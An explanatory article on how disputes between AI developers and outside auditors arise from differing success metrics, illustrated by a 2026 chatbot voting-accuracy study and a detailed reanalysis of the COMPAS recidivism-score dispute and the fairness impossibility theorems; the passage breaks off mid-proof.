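# How disputes are settled when AI auditors and developers use different success metrics

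## How two sound evaluations can disagree

An evaluation of an AI system is a test used to support a claim about what the system does or how well it does it. Both developers and auditors evaluate AI systems. An auditor is any evaluator outside the developer, such as a journalist, an academic, a nonprofit, a company or a government body. Developers and auditors sometimes publish opposite verdicts on the same system. Often one of them has made a mistake, and finding it settles the dispute. But two competent evaluations can also disagree because they use different success metrics. A success metric is the quantity, together with its scoring rule, that a party uses to decide whether a system has done well.

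The best-known case is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists judged it biased, while its developer judged it fair from the same records. In a later case, OpenAI and an outside tester published very different scores for one model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Disputes like these mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about which measure should count. Evidence can settle the first kind, but the second requires someone with the authority to decide.

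### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has seven parts: a claim, a version of the system, a set of cases, a setup for running them, a rule for scoring each output, a number that summarises the scores, and a threshold the evaluator sets for success. Changing any of these can change the verdict.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots on behalf of a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the study for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the findings and the companies' replies. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. A narrower scoring rule, which counts only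 errors that could mislead a voter (into missing a deadline, for example), gives 5.9%. Someone must decide what share of wrong answers is tolerable before either figure can count as a pass or a fail.

Evaluators often leave the claim vague. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) distinguish between a broad concept such as "reliability", an explicit definition of it, the test built on that definition, and the resulting measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the broad concept straight to the test. The choice of cases can then narrow the claim without anyone noticing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a "tool use" benchmark, which may sample only the behaviour that software can score easily, such as whether a call to an outside program succeeds.

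The setup includes the harness, the software that handles a model's prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness alone moved results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both 2025 models. A scoring rule also needs more detail than "right or wrong". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting results, requires evaluators to define correctness and to state how they count refusals, partial answers and malformed output. An evaluator who marks refusals as wrong will get a different score from one who drops them from the total, even if their transcripts are identical.

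Two evaluations can also disagree because they summarise the same results differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success anywhere in a family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when every try at every variant had to succeed. A buyer who can retry would reasonably quote a different figure from one who can't. A summary number can also hide differences between models. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with comparable accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks disagreed on 16% to 66% of the items.

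### One classifier, two verdicts

Suppose a college tests a classifier that flags students likely to fail a course. It runs the classifier for a term but keeps the flags hidden from everyone, so that they don't affect how students are treated. It then compares the flags with the results of 100 students, 50 each from its North and South campuses.

| Students | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then failed | 20 | 8 |
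| Flagged, then passed | 5 | 2 |
| Not flagged, then failed | 5 | 8 |
| Not flagged, then passed | 20 | 32 |

The developer checks how often flagged students failed. At North, 20 of the 25 flagged students failed, and at South, 8 of 10 did. The positive predictive value (the share of flagged people for whom the outcome occurs) is therefore 80% at both campuses. Among students without a flag, 20% failed at each campus. The classifier is calibrated, meaning that a given score, here a flag or its absence, corresponds to the same observed chance of the outcome in every group. A tutor can interpret a flag the same way at either campus. The developer reports that the classifier treats the campuses alike.

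The auditor begins with the students who passed. The classifier flagged 5 of the 25 at North and 2 of the 34 at South. The false positive rate, the share of passing students who were flagged, is therefore 20% at North and about 6% at South, so a passing student was more than three times as likely to be wrongly flagged at North. The false negative rate, the share of failing students who were not flagged, is higher at South, at 50% compared with 20% at North, so half of South's failing students would have had no warning. The auditor reports that the classifier treats the two campuses differently.

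Both reports are correct. The campuses differ in their base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome actually occurs, which is 50% at North and 32% at South. Adding ten thousand students in the same proportions would shrink both parties' margins of error but would not settle their disagreement.

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example in which half of the women and two-thirds of the men fail on parole. The false positive and false negative rates are both 40% for women and men alike, but a prediction of failure is right 60% of the time for women and 75% for men. Adjusting the men's predictions so that a forecast of success is as reliable as it is for women lowers the men's false negative rate to 20%, while the women's stays at 40%, so the error rates are no longer equal.

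### Five sources of disagreement

The literature has no settled list of reasons evaluations conflict. Later sections apply the working list below to real disputes. For each source of disagreement, the practical question is whether more data could resolve it.

A disagreement caused by one side's error is the easiest to settle, though rarely by collecting more of the same data. Epoch AI ran open models through several hosting companies and found that some hosts returned cut-off answers, or error messages that counted as failures. One host never received the setting that controls how hard the model GPT-OSS reasons, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Repeating that run would only have made an evaluator more confident in a false result, whereas checking the logs would settle the dispute.

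Sometimes the parties have tested different systems under the same name. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that in June 2026, outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found that it refused some of their prompts or routed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, avoids this confusion by defining the system under test as the complete served system, including its harness and route. The voting study raised the same problem. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that its own comparison of the two access routes had found similar responses. Giving both sides access to the paired responses could settle this factual disagreement.

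Different test conditions are harder, because several may be reasonable. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran three small open models on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and related traits, varying the prompt wording, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method within ordinary practice. On every benchmark, some choice of configuration reversed the ranking of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, all six possible orderings of the three appeared. They also give a formula for pass-or-fail verdicts. If a share *p* of *n* reasonable configurations puts a system above the threshold, two different configurations drawn at random give opposite verdicts with probability

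2*p*(1 − *p*) × *n*/(*n* − 1).

If two evaluators pick different configurations at random from the 48, they reach opposite results about 18% of the time when nine in ten configurations pass and about 51% of the time when half do. The experiment covers only small, compressed models, and larger ones may be steadier on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied prompts and randomness on a 198-question science benchmark, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread it could not distinguish from chance. On long tasks, however, conditions matter for strong models too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

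Anyone with access can run both setups and measure the gap between their results, but the right setup depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI argues that a claim about what a model can do calls for strong elicitation, a real effort to draw out the system's best performance, while a claim that one model beats another calls for shared conditions. If the parties haven't agreed which claim they are testing, more runs won't help them.

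A fourth source of disagreement is the definition of the outcome. Li and colleagues tested one model on three standard software packages' versions of TruthfulQA, and the scores spanned 21.7 percentage points. Each package scored something different. One used the probability of the full answers, and another used the probability of the letters A to D. In the voting dispute, Anthropic had earlier reported that two of its models triggered a web search on 92% and 95% of its test questions about the midterms. Anthropic was measuring whether the model looked something up, while the nonprofit measured whether the answer was right. More data on both measures would not settle which one to use unless the parties accepted some outside criterion, such as whether voters turn up on the right day with the right papers. A study could then find out which measure predicts it better.

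Last, the parties may agree on all the error counts but disagree about which errors matter. Berk and colleagues express part of this disagreement as a cost ratio, the number of false positives a classifier produces for each false negative. Data can't determine the correct ratio. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) grants that calibration and equal error rates each seem to capture something about fairness, but argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. It holds that a fair procedure appropriately weighs the interests of everyone it exposes to the risk of a wrong decision. A larger sample would not refute that argument.

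In a test by NPR, reporters pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for, and four of them gave lists of candidates after two or three prompts. OpenAI replied that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center said that any rule against endorsements "has to work every time". Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that users ask whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. A complete record of conversations would make that frequency exact but would not settle whether a rare failure is acceptable.

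### Why parties prefer different metrics

Developers and auditors can choose different metrics without bad faith. A developer's customers will mostly use its product in ordinary ways, so they ask about average performance. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of capability to test its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, because a stripped-down interface misses what users get. That reason is sound, and the request also benefits OpenAI because its models do better that way. A nonprofit concerned with elections has a duty to the one voter in 100 who misses the deadline, however well the system serves the other 99. Reputation also matters to everyone involved. Reporters and academics gain more notice from a failure than from a clean result. A high benchmark score helps a laboratory, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) observes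 that benchmarks can dominate the field's behaviour.

Access affects each side's choice of metric at least as much as motive does. Anthropic got its 0.01% figure by analyzing 250,000 conversations, which no outsider could have done. Outsiders can write prompts and count the failures. Each side tends to report what it can measure, and then comes to think of that as the natural metric.

### What makes a dispute adjudicable

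A dispute is adjudicable when a neutral party could decide it from available evidence by a rule fixed beforehand. The closest published idea comes from Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which adapts the conditions that accountants set before they accept an assurance engagement. For Zhao, a claim is auditable once it names the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the decision rule. A dispute between two parties needs somewhat more, six things in all:

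1. An agreed claim. "Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a record. A claim that all the emails with attachments which an agent sent to outside addresses in one month complied with a named policy can be checked.
2. A metric fixed beforehand, ideally through pre-registration, which means recording the question, metric and decision rule before any result is known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) wants every audit to apply criteria set in advance, and notes that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for the most advanced systems.
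3. Access to the evidence. A headline score is seldom enough: *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without results for each item nobody can work out what drives a benchmark score.
4. A decision rule that covers missing evidence. Under Zhao's rule, one verified violation contradicts a claim of full compliance, support requires proof that the records captured every relevant action, and anything else is undecidable. If a server has lost the log that should hold an approval, the honest verdict on that email is the third.
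5. A neutral decider. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks auditors from a system's own operators, through a separate firm that the audited company pays, up to third parties such as regulators. It grades an audit by its weakest element, so an independent firm that relies on the developer's own tools still gets a low mark.
6. A consequence, such as a refund, a corrected claim or a halted release. Without one, the losing side can go on quoting its own number.

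The college could have met the second and fourth conditions with one line in its contract. For the same 100 students, the auditor would win if that line limited the difference in false positive rates between the two campuses to five points, and the developer would win if it set the same limit for positive predictive values.

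## Reanalyses of the same records: the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial set of risk scores developed by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Software calculates the scores from a 137-item questionnaire, with some items answered by the defendant and others filled in from criminal records. It rates several risks from 1 to 10, including the risk of committing a new crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. American courts have consulted the scores when setting bail, sentencing and granting parole. In Broward County, Florida, officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

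In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that called COMPAS scores biased against black defendants. Northpointe rejected the charge in July in a 37-page report based on ProPublica's data. ProPublica had posted the data and its code online, and several outsiders used them to check both sides' claims over the next four years.

### How ProPublica matched scores to arrests

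Little independent evidence on risk tools existed when ProPublica began its analysis. A 2013 review of 19 tools by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh found that usually only one or two US studies had tested a tool's validity, and that the tool's developers had often run those studies.

According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records through 1 April 2016 from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates caused some false matches, and a random sample of 400 cases had an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

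ProPublica counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. It left out traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court hearing and charges for crimes that predated the score. The two-year window came from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners, so the company had little reason to object to it.

For its main comparison ProPublica set out to drop everyone with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people. It also merged the medium and high scores into one "higher risk" group. Its counts for the 3,696 black defendants were:

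| Black defendants | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

For the 2,454 white defendants they were:

| White defendants | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

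*Predicting Crime*, a chapter of the online course Elements of Data Science, recomputes the figures from the posted file and gets the same eight numbers.

### Two verdicts from eight numbers

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they had a new arrest, then compared their scores by race. Among those with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 black defendants had a higher-risk score, a false positive rate of 44.8%, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants. Of those with a new arrest, 461 of 966 white defendants had a low score (47.7%), compared with 532 of 1,901 black defendants (28.0%). ProPublica concluded that the score erred against black defendants and in favour of white ones.

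Northpointe compared new-arrest rates among defendants with similar scores. Of the black defendants with a higher-risk score, 1,369 of 2,174 had a new arrest, a positive predictive value of 63.0%. For white defendants it was 505 of 854, or 59.1%. Among those with low scores, 35% of black and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest. By this measure, a score means roughly the same thing for both groups, and the remaining difference favours black defendants, whose scores slightly understate their chance of arrest. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* summarises the company's case: ProPublica chose statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates, and the correct statistics show no bias. The base rates in the tables, meaning the share of each group with a new arrest, are 51.4% for black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants.

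Neither side disputed the other's arithmetic. ProPublica's own methods article gives the predictive values, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, alongside the error rates. Part of the dispute came from wording. *Machine Bias* reported that the formula was likely to "falsely flag" black defendants at almost twice the white rate, but that sentence did not name the denominator. A reader could easily take it to mean that nearly half of the flags on black defendants were wrong. The true share was 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants. Northpointe accused ProPublica of passing off one kind of error as the other. ProPublica replied in a technical response that the differences it had reported between black and white defendants were in true and false positive rates, and its figures support that.

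Each side could also cite a precedent. ProPublica took its row-by-row comparison from a 2006 study of a different risk tool, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army found that the tool had wrongly rated 42.7% of African Americans and 27.7% of white people as high risk. Northpointe's defenders could cite the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a professional code under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) faulted ProPublica for ignoring that code. The code is the closest thing in the dispute to a rule fixed beforehand, but it was written for educational and psychological tests, and nobody had made it a condition of using COMPAS in Broward County.

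### Quarrels over method

Many of Northpointe's objections concerned how ProPublica had done its sums, and most of these have an answer.

Northpointe complained that merging medium with high scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied that the company's own manual says both categories attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. When ProPublica repeated the count with only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Flores and colleagues ran the same check on a slightly smaller file of 5,278 people. They found rates of 42% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants when medium scores also counted as a flag, and 14% and 5% when only high scores did. They presented the change as a reason to doubt ProPublica's conclusion, but they too found a higher false positive rate for black defendants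 at both cut points.

The cut point does change the size of the disparity, but whether a higher one shrinks or widens it depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the tables of Flores and colleagues, raising the cut point shrinks the difference between the groups from about 20 percentage points to 9, while the ratio grows from about two to about three. Northpointe could fairly say that a higher cut point produces far fewer false alarms, and ProPublica could fairly say that it makes the disparity "starker".

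Flores and colleagues objected more fundamentally to cut points because COMPAS gives probabilities and never predicts whether a particular person will reoffend. If a medium score corresponds to a 55% chance of arrest, the score isn't proved wrong when no arrest follows. This describes the tool correctly, but a judge either releases a defendant or doesn't, so anyone who wants to know how the scores might affect defendants has to choose a cut point.

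The regressions were more contentious. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a model of how several factors together change the odds of an event, to 6,172 defendants. Holding age, sex, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later arrest constant, it reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to receive a higher-risk score. That figure applies to the model's baseline case, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior crimes and no later arrest. Under the published coefficients, he has about an 18% chance of a higher-risk score, and an otherwise identical black man has about a 26% chance, which is 45% more. For someone whose other characteristics put the chance at 50%, the same coefficient raises it to 62%, an increase of 23%.

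Northpointe called ProPublica's model misspecified, and Flores and colleagues found it strange to use a later arrest to predict an earlier score. ProPublica answered that it was testing whether race was related to the score when other factors were equal, not trying to predict arrests. Flores and colleagues then ran the regression in the usual direction, using the score to predict arrest. Among people of the same age, sex and score, the odds of a new arrest were 1.09 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. When one person with a new arrest was compared with one without, the person with the arrest had the higher score 70% of the time among black defendants and 69% of the time among white defendants.

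These results are compatible. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants with the same outcome, while Flores and colleagues compared the outcomes of defendants with the same score. These are the earlier row and column comparisons with controls added. A better regression would refine both answers but wouldn't settle which comparison to use.

The parties could have avoided one dispute about significance by agreeing on a threshold beforehand. In a second model, which followed people over time, ProPublica found that high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for black defendants was 2.99. The p-value for the difference, the probability of seeing one at least this large if none really existed, was 0.0574. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently by race. Flores and colleagues correctly objected that the p-value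 was above even the conventional limit of 0.05, and that a sample of over 10,000 called for a stricter limit.

ProPublica also made a mistake about base rates in its reply. It cited the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with a new arrest who had a higher-risk score, divided by the same share among people without a new arrest. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a higher score multiplies the starting odds of reoffending, and those odds were 0.65 for white defendants and 1.06 for black defendants. Multiplying them by the ratios gives odds of about 1.45 for white defendants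 and 1.70 for black defendants.

Northpointe noticed that some follow-up periods in ProPublica's time-based analysis overlapped. ProPublica checked, found four such cases among 10,985 defendants, apologised and reported that removing them did not change the results.

The objection about population is harder to classify. Flores and colleagues argued that Northpointe had built the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, so testing them on defendants awaiting trial was enough to discredit the study. ProPublica had chosen pretrial defendants because Broward County used the scores mostly on them. The objection is reasonable if the study was meant to test whether the scales work as designed. But ProPublica tested the right people for judging whether the scores treat Broward's defendants evenly, and in that case the mismatch is a reason to criticize the county for using the scales on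 them.

### An error that both sides missed

For three years, nobody in the published debate noticed the largest mistake in the data. Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission working independently of the agency, found it by plotting the dates when defendants received their scores, and reported it in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019).

ProPublica's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and did not belong in a two-year study. ProPublica removed these people only if they had no new arrest. The study therefore included 998 people scored after the cutoff, all of whom had been rearrested.

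Barenstein dropped all 998, leaving 6,216 people. The overall rearrest rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. As a check, Barenstein applied a method that allows for unequal follow-up to the fuller file of 10,331 people and got 34%, much nearer the corrected figure. The counts by race in the paper's appendix show what the correction does to each side's case:

| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
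|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

The correction doesn't change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and it removes none of them. The false negative rates barely change. They are calculated only from people with a new arrest, and the 998 people wrongly included had similar scores to the rest of that group, with 62% in the higher-risk category compared with 63% of those who belonged in the file. Positive predictive value is calculated from people both with and without a new arrest, so removing 998 rearrested people lowers it.

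ProPublica's mistake thus left its headline finding intact and made the tool look better on the metric its developer preferred. In the corrected data, more than half of the white defendants with a higher-risk score had no new arrest. The gap between the groups on this metric also widened, from 3.8 points to 6.0. If the score predicted equally well for both groups, chance would produce a gap as large as the published one about 5% of the time, and one as large as the corrected gap less than 1% of the time. Under the five-point limit imagined for the college's contract, Northpointe would have passed on the published data but failed on the corrected data. The gap still counts against ProPublica's charge, because black defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again more often than white defendants with one.

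Northpointe worked from ProPublica's processed files, as did Flores and colleagues, and both repeated the inflated rates. Northpointe had a strong incentive to find errors in ProPublica's work, but its long list of objections did not include this one. When two parties agree on a number, they may simply have taken it from the same file. Barenstein also found that ProPublica had dropped the last 756 people in the original file for no evident reason, and had calculated ages as of April 2016 instead of the date of scoring.

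### Arrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Northpointe's guide describes the score as a forecast of a new offence. The company's own 2009 validation study counted arrests that led to a charge and a court filing, and ProPublica based its own definition on the study's. Both sides therefore measured the actions of police and prosecutors but reported them as reoffending by the defendant.

Recorded and actual reoffending can differ in either direction. As *Predicting Crime* notes, most people who commit a crime are never charged with it, and the chance of a charge depends on where police patrol, whom they arrest and which cases prosecutors pursue. All of these may vary with the defendant's race. An arrest also doesn't prove that someone committed an offence. The Broward file has further gaps. Barenstein could not tell whether it would show the arrest of someone who had moved to another state, or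 whether some defendants had died.

A made-up case shows how much this could matter. If police had arrested every black defendant who reoffended but missed one in five of the white defendants who did, whatever their score, about 160 white defendants in the corrected counts would move from the "no new arrest" row to the row below. The positive predictive value for white defendants would rise from 49% to 61%, overtaking the 55% for black defendants. The white false positive rate would fall from 23% to 20%, widening the disparity ProPublica complained of. Unequal policing of this kind would undermine Northpointe's defence and strengthen ProPublica's charge. Needless arrests concentrated among black defendants would shift the figures in the same direction.

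If police missed one in five reoffenders among both black and white defendants, the dispute would change little. False positive rates would drop to 39% for black defendants and 20% for white defendants, and positive predictive values would rise to 68% and 61%. Whether police miss reoffenders at different rates in the two groups matters most, but the Broward records can't show that because they identify only the reoffenders whom police caught. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that their outcome was limited to arrests, and wrote that differing arrest rates "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system". The mention of the criminal justice system matters because Northpointe's argument from base rates is much stronger if the rates describe only the defendants.

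The score may also have changed the outcome it was supposed to predict. The college in the earlier example hid its flags for a term to prevent this, but Broward's officials could see the scores. Barenstein cites work by Bo Cowgill, who found that judges sometimes used the scores in bail decisions and that longer detention affected whether people reoffended. Reanalyzing the same records cannot show what would have happened to those defendants without a score.

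### The argument that secrecy mattered more

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that both sides were arguing over the wrong issue. They wrote that definitions of fairness conflict, but transparency is attainable, and errors go unnoticed without it. By the time *Machine Bias* appeared, Northpointe had given ProPublica the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

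To show what could go wrong, they tried to rebuild part of the formula from outside. Northpointe's practitioner guide gave an equation in which the violence score falls by a fixed amount for each year of age, and they understood the general score to work the same way. At any age, the lowest possible score should belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest is the current one. If the equation were right, those lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age. They formed a curve instead, with the general score falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

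The age curve weakens ProPublica's regression, which sorted defendants into three broad age bands. Age is correlated with race in the Broward data, so if scores fall steeply with age among the young, a model that treats everyone under 25 alike can attribute an effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve from the raw COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race reduced their best model's typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506 on the raw score. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

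That conclusion depends on assumptions that only the developer could verify. The researchers had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse, and they could not predict most of the variation that remained. Their result also does not change the error rates. They report that a simple model based on age alone would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, which could be read as a reason to drop the definition or as a warning about detaining people for being young.

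Rudin and colleagues also listed people whose scores looked too low. One man with 22 earlier arrests and 40 charges, including attempted armed robbery, had the lowest possible score for violence. A clerk may have mistyped his record, the software may have miscalculated, or the formula may give that score when applied correctly. The researchers could not tell which, and a defendant whose score looked too high would have been equally unable to find out why.

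Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the developer, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" meant for practitioners and left out the transformations applied to the variables. They also wrote that every agency using the tool already had full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation, and that "agency" did not include the person being scored. Jackson and Mendoza seemed to concede the central factual point, that age enters the formula nonlinearly.

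The exchange also cleared up facts that had been guesswork until the developer disclosed information. Jackson and Mendoza said that the formula counts arrests, where Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues reran their plots with arrests, a pattern in criminal history became somewhat clearer, which suggests that their first attempt had understated its role. In 2018, equivant had already objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk scores. Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of them.

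Rudin and colleagues said they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code. But the secrecy of the COMPAS formula can't explain why ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed, because false positive rates and predictive values are both calculated from scores and outcomes, which everyone had. Publishing every weight in the formula would have let defendants check their own scores, but the two organizations would still have reached opposite verdicts.

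### What changed, and what became of the tool

The reanalyses narrowed each side's claim. ProPublica can still say that among defendants with no new arrest, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score, but its evidence that race itself raised the scores is much weaker. Northpointe can still say that a given score predicted arrest about as well for both groups, but the difference between them was larger than it first reported, and the tool was wrong about nearly half the people it flagged. Reanalyzing the records could not settle whether a court should care more about defendants wrongly held or about the reliability of the flag.

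COMPAS remained in use after the dispute. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider it at sentencing, with written warnings. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft report prepared for a New Mexico jail, describes it as one of the most widely adopted tools of its kind, used in hundreds of jurisdictions. The weights in its formula are still proprietary. The jail uses it within 72 hours of admission to decide how securely to house people, and staff overrode its recommendation in about 4.8% of cases.

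Jackson and Mendoza carried out the jail's previous validation study in 2020. Severson repeated the validation with 40,170 bookings from April 2021 to December 2024, using several measures of predictive accuracy because recent research had warned against relying on one. The outcome this time was misconduct inside the jail, as recorded by its staff. The study was designed to compare results by age and sex, but not by race, which was the subject of the Broward dispute.

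## Mathematical results: why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe reached opposite conclusions from the same eight counts. In the autumn of 2016, researchers working independently proved that no tool could have met both sides' definitions of fairness in Broward County unless it was implausibly accurate, because black and white defendants had different arrest rates. Robert Long notes in *Fairness in machine learning* that Hunter and Schmidt, writing about bias in psychological tests in 1976, had already found that the two definitions "almost invariably conflict".

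### Chouldechova's identity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) links the disputed metrics in one equation that follows from their definitions. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, the outcome occurs for *pN* people. A tool with false negative rate FNR and false positive rate FPR correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of these people and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of the others.

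With a positive predictive value of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones must give the same number:

(1 − *p*) × FPR / [*p* × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranging gives the identity:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates, a tool cannot have the same predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate for both, except in extreme cases such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

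ProPublica's published counts for Broward County fit the equation:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest, *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1,901/1,795 = 1.06 | 966/1,488 = 0.65 |
| Wrong flags per correct flag, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805/1,369 = 0.59 | 349/505 = 0.69 |
| Share of new arrests flagged, 1 − FNR | 1,369/1,901 = 0.72 | 505/966 = 0.52 |
| Product, the false positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |

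They had to fit, because the other counts cancel when the three fractions are multiplied. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, the higher share of new arrests that had been flagged contributes 1.38, and the slightly better predictive value for black defendants contributes 0.85, which lowers the ratio. Different base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but they don't explain all of what ProPublica found.

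Suppose Northpointe had agreed to lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate of 23.5% without changing a flag's predictive value. Since the base rate is also fixed, the identity gives 1 − FNR = 0.235/(1.06 × 0.59), or about 0.38, so the false negative rate would rise from 28% to 62%. The tool would wrongly flag 384 fewer black defendants, but it would miss 653 more who were later arrested again.

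Northpointe could instead have matched both error rates for black defendants to those for white defendants. A flag would then have been correct 70% of the time for black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants, so a judge could no longer have interpreted it the same way for both groups.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Chouldechova's identity applies to yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions:

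1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a given score, a share equal to that score have the outcome.
2. Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who do have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates.

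The proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Divided by the size of the group, the average score equals the base rate, *p*. Now let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. The average score for the whole group is a weighted mix of the two, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

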